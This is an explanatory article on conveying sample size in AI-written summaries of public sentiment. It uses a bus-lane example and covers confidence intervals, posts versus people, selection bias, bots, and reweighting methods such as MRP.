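# How AI systems should convey sample size when summarizing public sentiment

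## What a summary of public sentiment claims

A sentiment summary is a short, software-written description of what a group of people think or feel. Shops, social media platforms, news apps and governments use AI systems to write these summaries from reviews, posts, comments and news reports. Suppose a daily digest includes the line "Residents are furious about the new bus lanes." The city has 200,000 adults. The system searched for posts about the lanes and found 340, of which it read 14, from 9 accounts. Eleven of the posts it read, from 7 accounts, object to the lanes. None of these numbers appears in the digest.

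The four numbers are counts of different things. The target population is the group a reader takes the summary to be about, in this case the city's 200,000 adults. The source pool is everything the system could have drawn on, here the 340 posts. The items read are the 14 posts the system used. The sample size is the number of distinct people who wrote those 14 posts, which is nine if each account belongs to a different person. Posts and people are easy to confuse, but someone who complained four times adds four to the number of posts and only one to the sample size.

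### Three readings of one sentence

"Residents are furious" contains no number and does not specify which residents. On the narrowest reading, it means only that most of the 14 posts read were objections. Anyone with the posts can check that in a few minutes, and would find that 79% of the posts, or 78% of the accounts, object. They would also have to check whether the objectors are furious. The sentence could be false even on this reading, because an objection like "I'd rather they had kept the parking" is hardly furious.

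A reader might instead take it as a claim about everyone who posted. The 14 posts are about 4% of the source pool. If all 326 unread posts praise the lanes, then 11 posts in 340 object, or 3%. If all 326 object, the figure is 337 in 340, or 99%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the system picked the 14 posts. A random draw would leave only sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the group it came from, which statisticians can estimate. If the system took the posts with the most replies, the usual formulas do not apply. The system could also read all 340 posts, which is not much text for a current language model.

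Most people would probably read the line as a claim about the whole city, since its subject is "residents" and not "some people on a forum". Nine adults are about one in 22,000 of the target population, and even 340 posts by 340 different people would cover less than 0.2% of it. A good poll also reaches only a small fraction of a country, so the main problem is selection bias. These nine people chose to post, and people who post about bus lanes may well differ from people who don't. Reading more posts does not fix this. Some of the nine may not even live in the city. A claim about residents also needs evidence about those who didn't post.

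Such evidence takes work to get from social media. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, sampled accounts that had posted about the major-party candidates before the 2020 US presidential election. A language model filled in something like a survey form for each account's owner, covering demographic traits and voting behaviour. The researchers then matched the labelled accounts to a stratification frame, a table of how many people of each type the population contains, so that they could estimate opinion for each type and combine the estimates in the types' true proportions. In an earlier version, *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), they described the unrepresentative online sample as the major modelling challenge. The bus-lane digest was produced without any of these steps, but it still has "residents" as its subject.

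People generalized from part of the public to the whole long before AI. In *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* (1937), the social psychologist Floyd Allport listed bad habits in writing about the public, several of which closely fit the digest. He used the term "group fallacy" for phrases such as "the public wants so and so", because the verb is often true of only some members of the group and the phrase hides the minorities a researcher should be looking for. He used "journalistic fallacy" for the belief that an opinion has wide support because it appears in print as "public sentiment". He blamed this partly on the digest journals of his day, which presented news items and editorials clipped from around the country as evidence of public opinion, with no statistical foundation.

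Allport also saw why redefining "the public" as the people who care about an issue can't settle the matter. If interest and opinion go together, the public for an opinion is whoever holds it, so the definition is circular. The digest would have the same problem if its publisher told critics that "residents" meant the residents who had posted about the lanes. People often post because they are annoyed, so reporting that these residents are annoyed would be nearly circular too.

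### How many, how strongly, and about what

Prevalence is the share of a stated group that holds a given view. "Seven of the nine accounts object" is a statement of prevalence, and so is "40% of the city's adults object", if somebody has measured it. Nobody can check a share if the group is unstated or the view is only a vaguely negative attitude.

The word "furious" describes how intense a feeling is, not how many people share it. In a hypothetical city of 200,000 adults, 10,000 are enraged by the bus lanes and the rest don't care. In another city of the same size, 120,000 are mildly irritated and nobody is enraged. A summary of posts from the first city would probably sound angrier, although twelve times as many people object in the second.

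Intensity of opinion also matters. Allport gave the example of a nationwide poll in which a substantial majority of Americans favoured birth control, although little legislation to support it had appeared. He thought the majority did not want it badly enough to organise, while the minority opposed to it felt very intensely. A councillor who wants to know how many people will come to protest at the next meeting may learn more from nine angry accounts than from a poll, but it would be a mistake to use those accounts to forecast a referendum.

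A summary can also list the themes that people raise, and it may not need to say what share of people raise each one. Suppose the posts about the lanes mention lost parking, delivery vans with nowhere to stop, and a wheelchair user who can no longer get from the bus stop to the pharmacy. The council should hear about the pharmacy even if only one person in the city has the problem. "Posts mention parking, deliveries and wheelchair access" is true as long as at least one post mentions each, even if everyone else in the city loves the lanes. The 14 posts cannot show that the list is complete, because any of the 326 unread posts might raise something new.

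### The systems that write these summaries

Several kinds of software produce sentences like the one about the bus lanes, and the gap between source pool and target population differs among them. Review highlights, the short paragraphs above a product's customer reviews, use those reviews as their source pool, but shoppers will usually take the highlights to describe buyers in general. Summaries of trending topics and comment threads condense users' posts on a platform, and it is often unclear whether they describe the people in the thread, the platform's users, or the country. A news digest may draw on a reporter's sentence about what people think, in which case the system cannot count the people behind it.

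Consultation tools sort and condense the comments citizens submit when a government asks for views on a plan. The source pool is clearly defined, because officials hold every submission and can have the software process them all. But the plan affects many more people than those who wrote in. Governments also use language models outside consultations. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that US federal agencies increasingly use them to analyse and simulate public opinion.

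Sample size is hardest to define for chatbots. When someone asks "what do people think of the new bus lanes?", a chatbot may search the web and summarise a handful of pages, or it may answer without searching, from patterns the model learned in training. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center compares this second kind of answer to social media analytics, because models learn from what millions of real people have written. But the essay notes that a chatbot will also respond to questions nobody has ever posted about. In that case there are no items to count, so the sample size is undefined rather than small.

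When a system does work from retrieved text, search software finds posts that match the topic, ranks them, and places the text of a fixed number from the top in the language model's input, together with an instruction, for example to summarise what residents think. The model then produces the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the input and the words it has already produced, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The model learned these probabilities from a very large body of text, and developers usually adjust them with further training on what makes a good answer. No step in this process counts people unless a designer adds one. The model cannot report that the search found 340 posts, or that nine accounts wrote the 14 posts it received, if that information is not in the input.

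### Whether there is an opinion to find

The discussion so far has assumed that some percentage of the city's adults object to the bus lanes whether or not anyone asks them. Scholars have long argued about that assumption. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) traces the difficulty to the term "public opinion." The term refers both to beliefs that members of a political community already hold, which a survey finds, and to responses that researchers elicit with imperfect instruments, which the survey helps to create.

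Allport gave a good reason to believe that opinions can exist before anyone measures them. He pointed out that great numbers of Germans and Italians in 1937 might hold views about their rulers that they did not dare to reveal. Those views could matter a great deal even though no instrument had recorded them.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the best-known case for the opposing view in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He argued that polls assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. To show that the last assumption is false, he counted the questions on education in French polling institutes' files. He found fewer than twenty from 1960 to 1963 and more than two hundred after the upheaval of May 1968, once education had become a political problem.

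His objection to the first assumption concerns people who give no answer. Suppose a poll on the government finds 20% in favour, 50% against and 30% with no reply. Dropping the non-replies raises opposition from 50% to 71%, though nobody has changed their mind. The bus-lane digest also drops non-replies, on a far larger scale. If the nine accounts belong to nine adult residents, it leaves out the other 199,991 adults.

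*Big data challenges for the social sciences* (2016) points out that Bourdieu, despite his title, denied only that public opinion exists in the sense that pollsters and the users of polls tacitly assume. A milder version of his point, that "what Americans want" depends on which question a pollster chose to ask, is hard to dispute. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Can Help Fix Polling* describes recent US polls on Iran. In one, a majority would not accept a peace that left the Iranian regime in place. In another, two-thirds prioritised low gas prices, and the same proportion thought it important to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. People can sincerely give all of these answers.

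One advantage of posts here is that people write them without being asked a question. Some scholars would go further and treat online argument as closer to real public opinion than a poll. According to *Research Synthesis* (2021), an essay in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, the idea of public opinion as a sum of equally weighted, anonymous answers came in with survey research, and earlier writers thought of it as something social that changes as people talk. The sociologist Herbert Blumer defined a public as the people discussing an issue at a given time, and held that a poll cannot measure them because they take part to different degrees, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion*. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) describe a case that suits this view, the dispute over an algorithm for allocating donor kidneys in the United States. The debate shaped what doctors,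 patients and donor families believed an acceptable algorithm would look like, and they argued for a decade before reaching a rough consensus that a poll in the first year could not have found.

Whether people hold an opinion before anyone asks probably varies with the topic and the person. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *What is "public opinion"?*, writes that some survey items have a well-defined opinion behind them and some do not. A driver whose van can no longer stop outside a shop already has a view of the bus lanes, while many other residents would make one up on the spot. Gelman was responding to a report about a company that gathers posts from local forums and messaging apps to determine "public sentiment". He said the company seemed to be measuring something, but he wasn't quite sure what. If opinions exist beforehand, the digest's nine self-selected accounts are weak evidence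 of how many residents object. If a public is the people engaged in an argument, the nine do belong to it, but then "residents" is the wrong word for them.

A published summary can also change the opinion it describes. Allport noticed that a newspaper editor who claims to voice public opinion sways officials and encourages readers who already agree. Those readers then speak up more, and the editor grows more confident. In a later article, *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*, he added that people who do not know what others think are easily persuaded that a certain view is the majority's. An AI digest can reach the councillors and the residents on the same morning, and the posts they write in response can become sources for the next day's digest.

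*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. The extreme case is a synthetic survey, in which a model's answers replace people's entirely, so the research is no longer based on the people it is supposed to represent. For now, such surveys are also inaccurate. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that surveys of "digital twins", simulated stand-ins for human respondents, estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially likely for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

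## What the number of reactions can establish

Suppose the owners of the nine accounts were a random sample of the city's 200,000 adults. This assumption favors the digest's claim, but it leaves chance as the only source of error, and a larger sample reduces that error. If a random sample of nine can't show that most residents object, then the nine self-selected adults can't show it either.

### How much a share varies by chance

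If exactly half the city objected to the lanes, about 9% of random samples of nine people would still include seven or more objectors. The digest's result could plausibly have come from an evenly divided city.

The standard error measures how much a share typically varies from one random sample to the next. For a yes-or-no question the formula is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of people in the sample and p is the share who object. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Strictly, p should be the true share in the whole city, but nobody knows that, so the textbook method uses the sample's share instead. For seven objectors out of nine, that gives a standard error of 13.9 percentage points.

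The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample's share, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its middle. Newspapers call that distance the "margin of error" when they report polls. The 95% means that if someone drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true share. People often misread it as the probability that one particular interval is right.

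When seven of nine reactions are objections, the textbook interval runs from 51% to 105%. Readers can see that the upper end is impossible, but the lower end does more harm because it is just above half and so appears to show that most residents object.

### Why the textbook margin fails, and what to use instead

The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages from large random samples follow a bell curve. Nine people are not a large sample, and their share can take only ten values, from 0/9 to 9/9. The method also estimates the standard error from the sample's own share, so a sample that is lopsided by chance produces an interval that is too narrow.

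Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% confidence interval contains the true share. When the true share is 50%, the interval contains it 85.4% of the time with 12 people and 91.9% with 40. This rate doesn't rise steadily with sample size, since it is 95.1% with 17 people and 90.4% with 18. With nine people, the same calculation gives 82%.

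Researchers who test language models have the same problem, because a model answering a question right or wrong is statistically like a resident objecting or not. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

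Wilson's interval includes every possible true share that is within 1.96 standard errors of the sample share, using the standard error that the true share would produce. If half the city objects, the standard error for nine people is 16.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 32.7. The observed 77.8% is 27.8 points above 50%, so the interval includes 50%. The textbook method uses a smaller standard error, which gives a margin of 27.2 points and narrowly excludes 50%.

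Nobody has to check the possible shares one by one, because a single formula gives both ends of the interval:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [ z√n / (n + z²) ] × √( p(1 − p) + z²/(4n) )

Here x is the number of people who object, n is the sample size, p is x divided by n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first fraction is the middle of the interval. Since z² is about 3.84, the middle is close to the share of objectors you would get after adding two imaginary objectors and two imaginary non-objectors to the sample. This moves the middle from p towards 50%, by a lot for nine people and hardly at all for a thousand. In the example, it moves from 78% to 69%.

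The rest of the formula gives the distance from the middle of the interval to either end. The p(1 − p) under the root is the same quantity as in the standard error. The term z²/(4n), which shrinks as n grows, is included because a small sample's share is a poor guide to how much samples vary. Multiplying the root by the factor in square brackets gives the distance, which is 24 percentage points for seven out of nine. The interval is therefore about 45% to 94%.

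### Counting people and not posts

The digest's system read 14 posts, and 11 of them object. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 52% to 92% for the posts, which seems to support "most residents object". Seven of the nine accounts object, and their interval of 45% to 94% does not support that claim because it extends below 50%. The Jeffreys interval, for which Brown and colleagues print a table, is similar, at 53% to 94% for the posts and 46% to 95% for the accounts.

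The two intervals overlap almost completely, and 50% matters only because the word "most" depends on it. Still, only the accounts can support a claim about residents, because the formulas assume that every item is a separate random draw, and a second post by the same person isn't one. Someone who hated the lanes on Tuesday will almost certainly hate them on Thursday, so you learn almost nothing about the rest of the city from Thursday's post.

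Scientists also make the mistake of counting repeated measurements of the same person as separate data points. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this inflating the units of analysis, and gives the example of a study that measures ten participants twice. With ten data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the researchers treat the 20 measurements as separate data points, the threshold falls to 0.44.

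How much another post from the same person adds to the sample depends on how alike that person's posts are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a corrected standard error that acts as a "sliding scale" for related test questions. A group of questions counts as one observation if its results always agree, while each question counts in full if the results are unrelated.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to account for several posts coming from the same person. Here m is the number of posts per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between posts by the same person. ρ is 0 if those posts are no more alike than posts by strangers and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would be equally informative. If ρ is 1, a hundred posts by ten people, ten each,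 are only as informative as ten randomly chosen people.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a maths test for language models to measure the effect of drawing the same number of problems from fewer templates. The test contains many variants of each template, much as a set of posts can contain many from one resident. The standard deviation of a model's score from one draw to the next was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only ten. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about as wide as before, so the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

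Clustering does not always matter this much. For the maths templates, ρ was about 0.74, so by the simple formula 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. For a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04, so tasks from the same project were nearly as informative as unrelated ones. Posts by one person for or against the same bus lanes are surely closer to the maths templates. Counting each account once may lose a little information, but it is simple and errs on the side of caution.

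On social media, the number of posts can be far larger than the number of people who wrote them. Pew Research Center tracked the public accounts of a sample of US adults on Twitter from June to September 2021 and found that the most active quarter of users produced 97% of the tweets. A random hundred of those tweets would include about three from the other three-quarters of users.

A count of posts can support a claim about posts. If the system had drawn its 14 posts at random from the 340 it found, 52% to 92% would be a fair interval for the share of those 340 that object. This would give some support to the claim that most posts about the bus lanes object to them, but not to the claim that most residents do.

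### When nobody disagrees

If all nine accounts in the example objected instead, a summary could easily say that residents are united against the lanes. The textbook formula would appear to support that claim, because p(1 − p) is zero when everyone agrees, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

But a random nine can miss a sizeable minority. If 10% of the city likes the lanes, the chance that none of the nine does is 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, or 39%. To find how large the minority could be, look for the share of dissenters, d, at which a sample with no dissent would turn up only 5% of the time:

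(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine people, d is about 28%, which in this city is more than 56,000 adults. This is a one-sided 95% bound, so the whole 5% risk of error is that dissent is higher. Wilson's interval splits the risk between both ends and gives a similar upper limit of 30%. Using the 14 posts instead of the nine people would lower the one-sided bound to 19%, which is too low if the extra posts only repeat what the same people had already said.

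For larger samples, the rule of three is a useful shortcut. If none of n people dissents, the upper bound on the rate of dissent is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. None of the published series they examined recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

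The rule of three, which divides three by the sample size to get an upper bound on dissent when no one in the sample dissents, is suggested for samples of more than 30. It is only slightly off at 20, giving 15% where the exact figure is 14%. At nine it gives 33% where the exact figure is 28%, so the exact formula is better there. To show that dissent is below 5%, a summary needs about 60 randomly chosen people with no dissenter among them, or about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. A unanimous sample of nine can't rule out that 28% of the city disagrees, but it doesn't suggest that 28% does.

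### The size of the sample and the size of the city

The same observed share supports very different claims at different sample sizes. In each row of this table, 80% of the sample objects.

| People in the sample | People who object | Wilson 95% interval | Textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 55% to 105% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 72% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 78% to 82% |

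With ten people, the true share could be anywhere from just under half to nearly everyone. With a hundred, it is safe to say "most" and fair to say "about 80%". The two methods also give closer results as the sample grows, so the textbook margin introduces little error in an ordinary national poll.

The number of people needed to justify saying "most" depends on how lopsided opinion is. If 14 of 18 people had objected, the same share as seven of nine, the Wilson interval would be 55% to 91%, and the digest could have said that most of the city objected, provided the 18 were a random sample. If only 55% of the sample objects, ruling out an even split takes about 385 people.

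The city's population does not appear in any of these formulas. If 80% of people object, each randomly chosen person has an 80% chance of being an objector, whether in a town or a country. A random sample of 1,000 is therefore about as informative about a country as about a town, though many people find this hard to believe. Population size starts to matter only when the sample includes a large part of the population, because fewer people's views then remain unknown.

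Statisticians allow for this with the finite population correction, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the population in the sample. *Finite Populations Corrections*, guidance from PEAS, a British project on survey analysis, gives the resulting reduction as 0.5% for a sample of one person in 100, 5% for one in ten, and about 30% for one in two. It advises that the correction is unnecessary when the fraction is below about 5%. For the 1,000 people in the table, the margin of error is about 2.5 points in both a city of 200,000 and a country of 60 million, but 1.8 points in a town of 2,000 adults.

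### When the system has read everything

If f is 1, the correction and the sampling error are both zero. Suppose the system reads all 340 posts about the bus lanes and 238 of them object. The statement "70% of the posts we found object" then needs no margin of error, because the system left no posts unread. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) makes the same point about data that cover a whole population, and notes that researchers typically report standard errors for such data anyway.

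When software reads every response to a government consultation, or every review of a shop's kettle, its count of those responses has no sampling error, so adding "plus or minus five points" would be misleading. The software can still misread responses, for instance by counting the sarcastic "great, another bus lane" as praise, but the number of responses doesn't determine how wide a margin to allow for those mistakes.

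The claim must also be limited to the items counted. PEAS illustrates this with a survey of Scottish guesthouses. How many tourists they could accommodate in 2004 is a fact about a fixed group, and a full count would settle it. But someone planning future accommodation who asks whether seaside guesthouses tend to be fuller than others is asking about a wider pattern, so the correction does not apply. Similarly, "212 of the kettle's 250 reviews praise it" is exact, while "buyers like this kettle" includes people who never wrote a review, and perhaps people who haven't bought it yet.

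Claims about causes also remain uncertain after a full count. If a system reads all 250 reviews and reports that a new lid made customers less satisfied, that claim depends on how satisfied the same customers would have been with the old lid, which nobody observed.

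## Why many reactions may still not represent the public

The nine people who wrote the bus-lane posts chose to do so, and residents who dislike the lanes may be more likely to post than those who are content with them.

Suppose that objectors are three times as likely to post as everyone else. The seven objectors then have to be divided by three before anyone compares them with the two people who didn't object. Seven divided by three is 2.33, and 2.33 out of 4.33 is 54%. So a city in which 54% of adults object would, on average, produce posts in which 78% of the authors object. As a formula:

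share of the city that objects = (x/k) / (x/k + y)

Here x is the number of posters who object, y is the number who don't, and k is how many times more likely objectors are to post than non-objectors.

| Objectors' likelihood of posting, compared with others (k) | Share of the city that objects, if 7 of 9 posters do |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 88% |
| Equally likely | 78% |
| 2 times as likely | 64% |
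| 3 times | 54% |
| 5 times | 41% |
| 10 times | 26% |

The first row is there because the bias can also be in the opposite direction. If supporters of the lanes are organised and opponents fear an argument with their neighbours, the posts will understate the opposition.

Collecting more posts would not correct for objectors being more likely to post. With 700 objectors among 900 posters, the 95% interval for a random sample would run from 75% to 80%. But if objectors are three times as likely to post as other people, dividing their number by three to correct for this lowers the estimate to 54%.

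Nobody can calculate k from the posts alone, because they contain no information about the people who stayed silent. You could ask a random sample of residents what they think and whether they had posted, but that poll would measure public opinion directly, so you wouldn't need the posts. Even so, a rough estimate of k is useful. In this example, "most residents object" is true only if k is below 3.5, and a ratio of 3.5 seems plausible for a subject that mainly moves people to complain.

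### Why a small bias ruins a large sample

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage this kind of selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample's average, random or not, is the product of three terms:

error = r × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

The error is the sample's share minus the population's share, N is the number of people in the population, and n is the number in the sample.

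Here, r is the correlation, across all N adults in the city, between whether a person objects (scored 1 or 0) and whether they are in the sample (also scored 1 or 0). It is zero if objectors are as likely as others to be in the sample, and positive if they are more likely. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

The middle term depends on how many people the sample leaves out for each person it includes. If the sample includes everyone, this term is zero and so is the error. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion, which for a yes-or-no question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the population that objects. It is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split, and zero when everyone agrees, in which case any sample will give the right answer.

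The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as their recorded opinions are genuine. Random sampling works because it keeps r tiny, typically around 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.002 in a city of 200,000 adults.

Suppose that 2,000 of those adults post about the lanes, that the city is evenly divided, and that r is 0.05, a correlation many researchers would dismiss as small. The middle term is √(198,000/2,000), or 9.95, so the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.25. About 75% of the people who post will object to the lanes, compared with 50% of all adults in the city.

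Asking four people at random would typically give an error of 25 points, so these 2,000 people are about as informative as four random respondents. Meng's formula for the effective sample size, n/(N − n) divided by r², gives the same answer, since 1/99 divided by 0.0025 is about 4.

The correlation of 0.05 is stronger than it looks. In this example, 1,500 of the city's 100,000 objectors posted, compared with 500 of the 100,000 others, which is the threefold difference from before. When only 1% of an evenly divided population posts, r can't exceed about 0.10, even if every poster objects. The ratio of posting rates is therefore easier to interpret when judging a set of posts.

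If 20,000 people had posted in the same proportions, 75% would still object, and their posts would still be about as informative as a random sample of four people. But the textbook margin of error would fall from 1.9 points to 0.6. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Population size hardly matters for a random sample, but it matters in Meng's analysis. If r stays the same, the error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population size, N. But r need not stay the same. If the 2,000 posters came from an evenly divided country of 60 million, and objectors were again three times as likely to post, r would be only 0.003, but the error would still be 25 points.

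After an election, each candidate's true share of the vote is known, so r can be calculated. Meng found an r of about −0.005 for reported votes for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible US voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The problem persisted eight years later. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 2024 election survey of 60,000 people, whose organisers had picked respondents to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The responses from 4,222 people in Texas gave an estimate of Trump's vote share only as accurate as a random sample of 19 would give, and the 88 responses in Wyoming were equivalent to a random sample of 17. Including non-voters explains little of the error, since counting only confirmed voters cut the typical state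 error from 13 points to 12.

### Very large surveys that missed

Researchers could also compare surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the CDC's count with estimates from three online surveys of how many US adults had had a first dose.

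| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, yet its margin of error was too small to see on the researchers' graph. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margins of error were far wider and included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count has errors too, but even a 10% error would explain less than ten points of the 17-point gap between it and the Facebook survey.

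The small survey did better largely because of how its participants were recruited. Ipsos recruited its panel by postal address, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users through their news feeds. Its organisers also didn't adjust for education, and the survey underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points.

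Education can't be the whole explanation. The Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, and its survey still missed by 14 points. Presumably the people who answered its texts and emails differed from people of the same age, race and education who didn't.

A biased source can get even the trend wrong, because its bias can change over time. Both large surveys were off by only a few points in January, but their errors grew through the spring. A digest reporting that "anger over the bus lanes is growing" has the same problem, because a rise in angry posts may only mean that angry people have started posting more.

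### Who writes the posts

The large surveys at least invited people to answer, whereas social media posts come only from residents who decide to post, and most never will. Only 21% of US adults use X and 26% use Reddit, according to Pew survey results in PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026). Even among US social media users, 70% never or rarely post or share about political and social issues and only 9% post about them often, according to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*.

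Pew Research Center (2019) examined a year of public tweets by US adults and found that the median user never tweeted about national politics and that 69% did so at most once. In *The Funhouse Mirror*, the Sustainable Media Center's write-up of an interview with psychologist Jay Van Bavel, he said that about 10% of US accounts produce 97% of political posts. That figure matches Pew's Twitter data from 2018 and 2019, so it may not describe the platforms of 2026.

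Even when a small share of users writes most of the posts, those posts can give a roughly accurate, if repetitive, picture of opinion as long as those users hold the same views as everyone else. There is some evidence that this is partly true. A separate analysis by Pew Research Center (April 2019) found that the most active 10% of US users wrote 80% of the tweets, yet differed only modestly from other users in many of their attitudes.

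Van Bavel thinks the people who post about politics are different. In the interview, he described them as coming from the extremes, with the most extreme also the most hostile. In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, a lecture published in October 2026, Van Bavel (2026) similarly argues that platforms have amplified a small set of extreme voices, and that this might not matter if those voices reflected what most people believe, as a representative poll does. The two findings are compatible because someone who tweets all day about basketball counts as a heavy user in Pew's data but isn't one of the political posters Van Bavel describes. A sentiment summary about a public controversy draws on those political posters, so Van Bavel's description is more relevant.

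Readers tend to take what they see online as normal. In their review *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline. The result is pluralistic ignorance, a false belief about what others think. They report that toxic accounts make up 3% of active accounts but produce 33% of all content. An AI summary may make this worse, because a single sentence about "residents" leaves out the repeated names that someone scrolling through the thread could notice.

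The direction of a platform's bias is also hard to guess. Van Bavel (2025), in *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet for the Rest of Us?*, writes that twelve accounts created most of the vaccine misinformation on Facebook during the pandemic, which gave the false impression that many people were hesitant to get vaccinated. The Delphi-Facebook survey, which recruited its respondents on the same platform, greatly overestimated how many Americans were vaccinated. Summaries of the posts and the survey could therefore have been wrong in opposite directions.

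### Accounts that are not people

The discussion so far has assumed that every post comes from a real person with a real opinion. Bots, paid posters and people with several accounts violate that assumption, so the condition that Meng's identity requires no longer holds.

The most credible estimates put bots at 9% to 15% of active users on X, according to *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, though they date from when it was still Twitter. The article notes that this is close to the share of bogus respondents in online surveys. It also argues that coordinated campaigns do little harm to a poll of social media users, because they usually involve only dozens or hundreds of accounts, few of which would turn up in a random draw from millions.

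That defence is fair for a national poll, but it doesn't work for the bus-lane digest, which relies on nine accounts. If one resident runs five of the seven objecting accounts, there are really three objectors among five people. Counting accounts instead of posts doesn't correct for someone who registers repeatedly.

Fake reviews also distort ratings most when there are few genuine ones. If the seller of the kettle with 212 positive reviews out of 250 bought 60 of the positive ones, the genuine figure is 152 out of 190, so the fakes raised approval only from 80% to 85%. If a newer kettle has 20 genuine reviews, half of them positive, and its seller buys 30 positive ones, 40 of its 50 reviews are now positive. An AI system might well report that customers love this kettle, although half of the genuine reviewers dislike it. A rival could also lower a kettle's rating by buying negative reviews.

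Generative AI has made convincing bots cheap to produce. Cerina and Duch worry about these more than about older bots, and they make no strong claims about how long their method will stay viable. They reject the idea that such bots would echo real opinion and so do no harm, because studies of simulated personas have found serious limits to the credibility of the personas' views.

### Correcting for who posts

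Social media posts can still be useful evidence of public opinion. Statisticians have long worked with unrepresentative samples. *nonprobsvy* (2025), a paper on software for such data, explains that most methods reweight the sample to match known population totals.

Suppose that 100 residents post about the lanes and 80 of them drive to work. Seventy-two of the drivers object, as do six of the other 20, so 78% of the posters object. If the census shows that only 40% of the city's adults drive to work, the 90% objection rate among drivers should get a weight of 0.4 and the 30% rate among the others a weight of 0.6, which gives an estimate of 54% for the city. This method is called poststratification, and Cerina and Duch used it in their study of the 2020 election.

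This is easy to do by hand with two types. But Cerina and Duch divided US adults by state, gender, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote, which made 117,844 types. Their main sample had 4,459 Twitter accounts, so nearly all the types had nobody in the sample.

Multilevel regression helps estimate support for a candidate in groups with few or no respondents. It treats a person's probability of backing the candidate as the combined effect of their traits, so an estimate for older Black men in Alabama can draw on data from other Alabamians, other older people and other Black voters. Where there is little data on a trait, the model pulls its estimated effect towards the average. The full procedure is called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP.

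The language model guessed each account owner's traits from their profile and ten tweets. Its guesses agreed moderately with those of human labellers, but some were far off. In a sample of 1,000 users, the model would put about 590 more people in the top income bracket than the humans would.

In simulations with heavily skewed online samples, the average bias of MRP alone was about nine points worse than with random sampling. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction for the chance that a candidate's supporters are scarcer on the platform than in the electorate, which reduced the excess bias to 1.5 points. The correction requires each candidate's true national support, which the researchers took from FiveThirtyEight's polling averages for the 2020 election.

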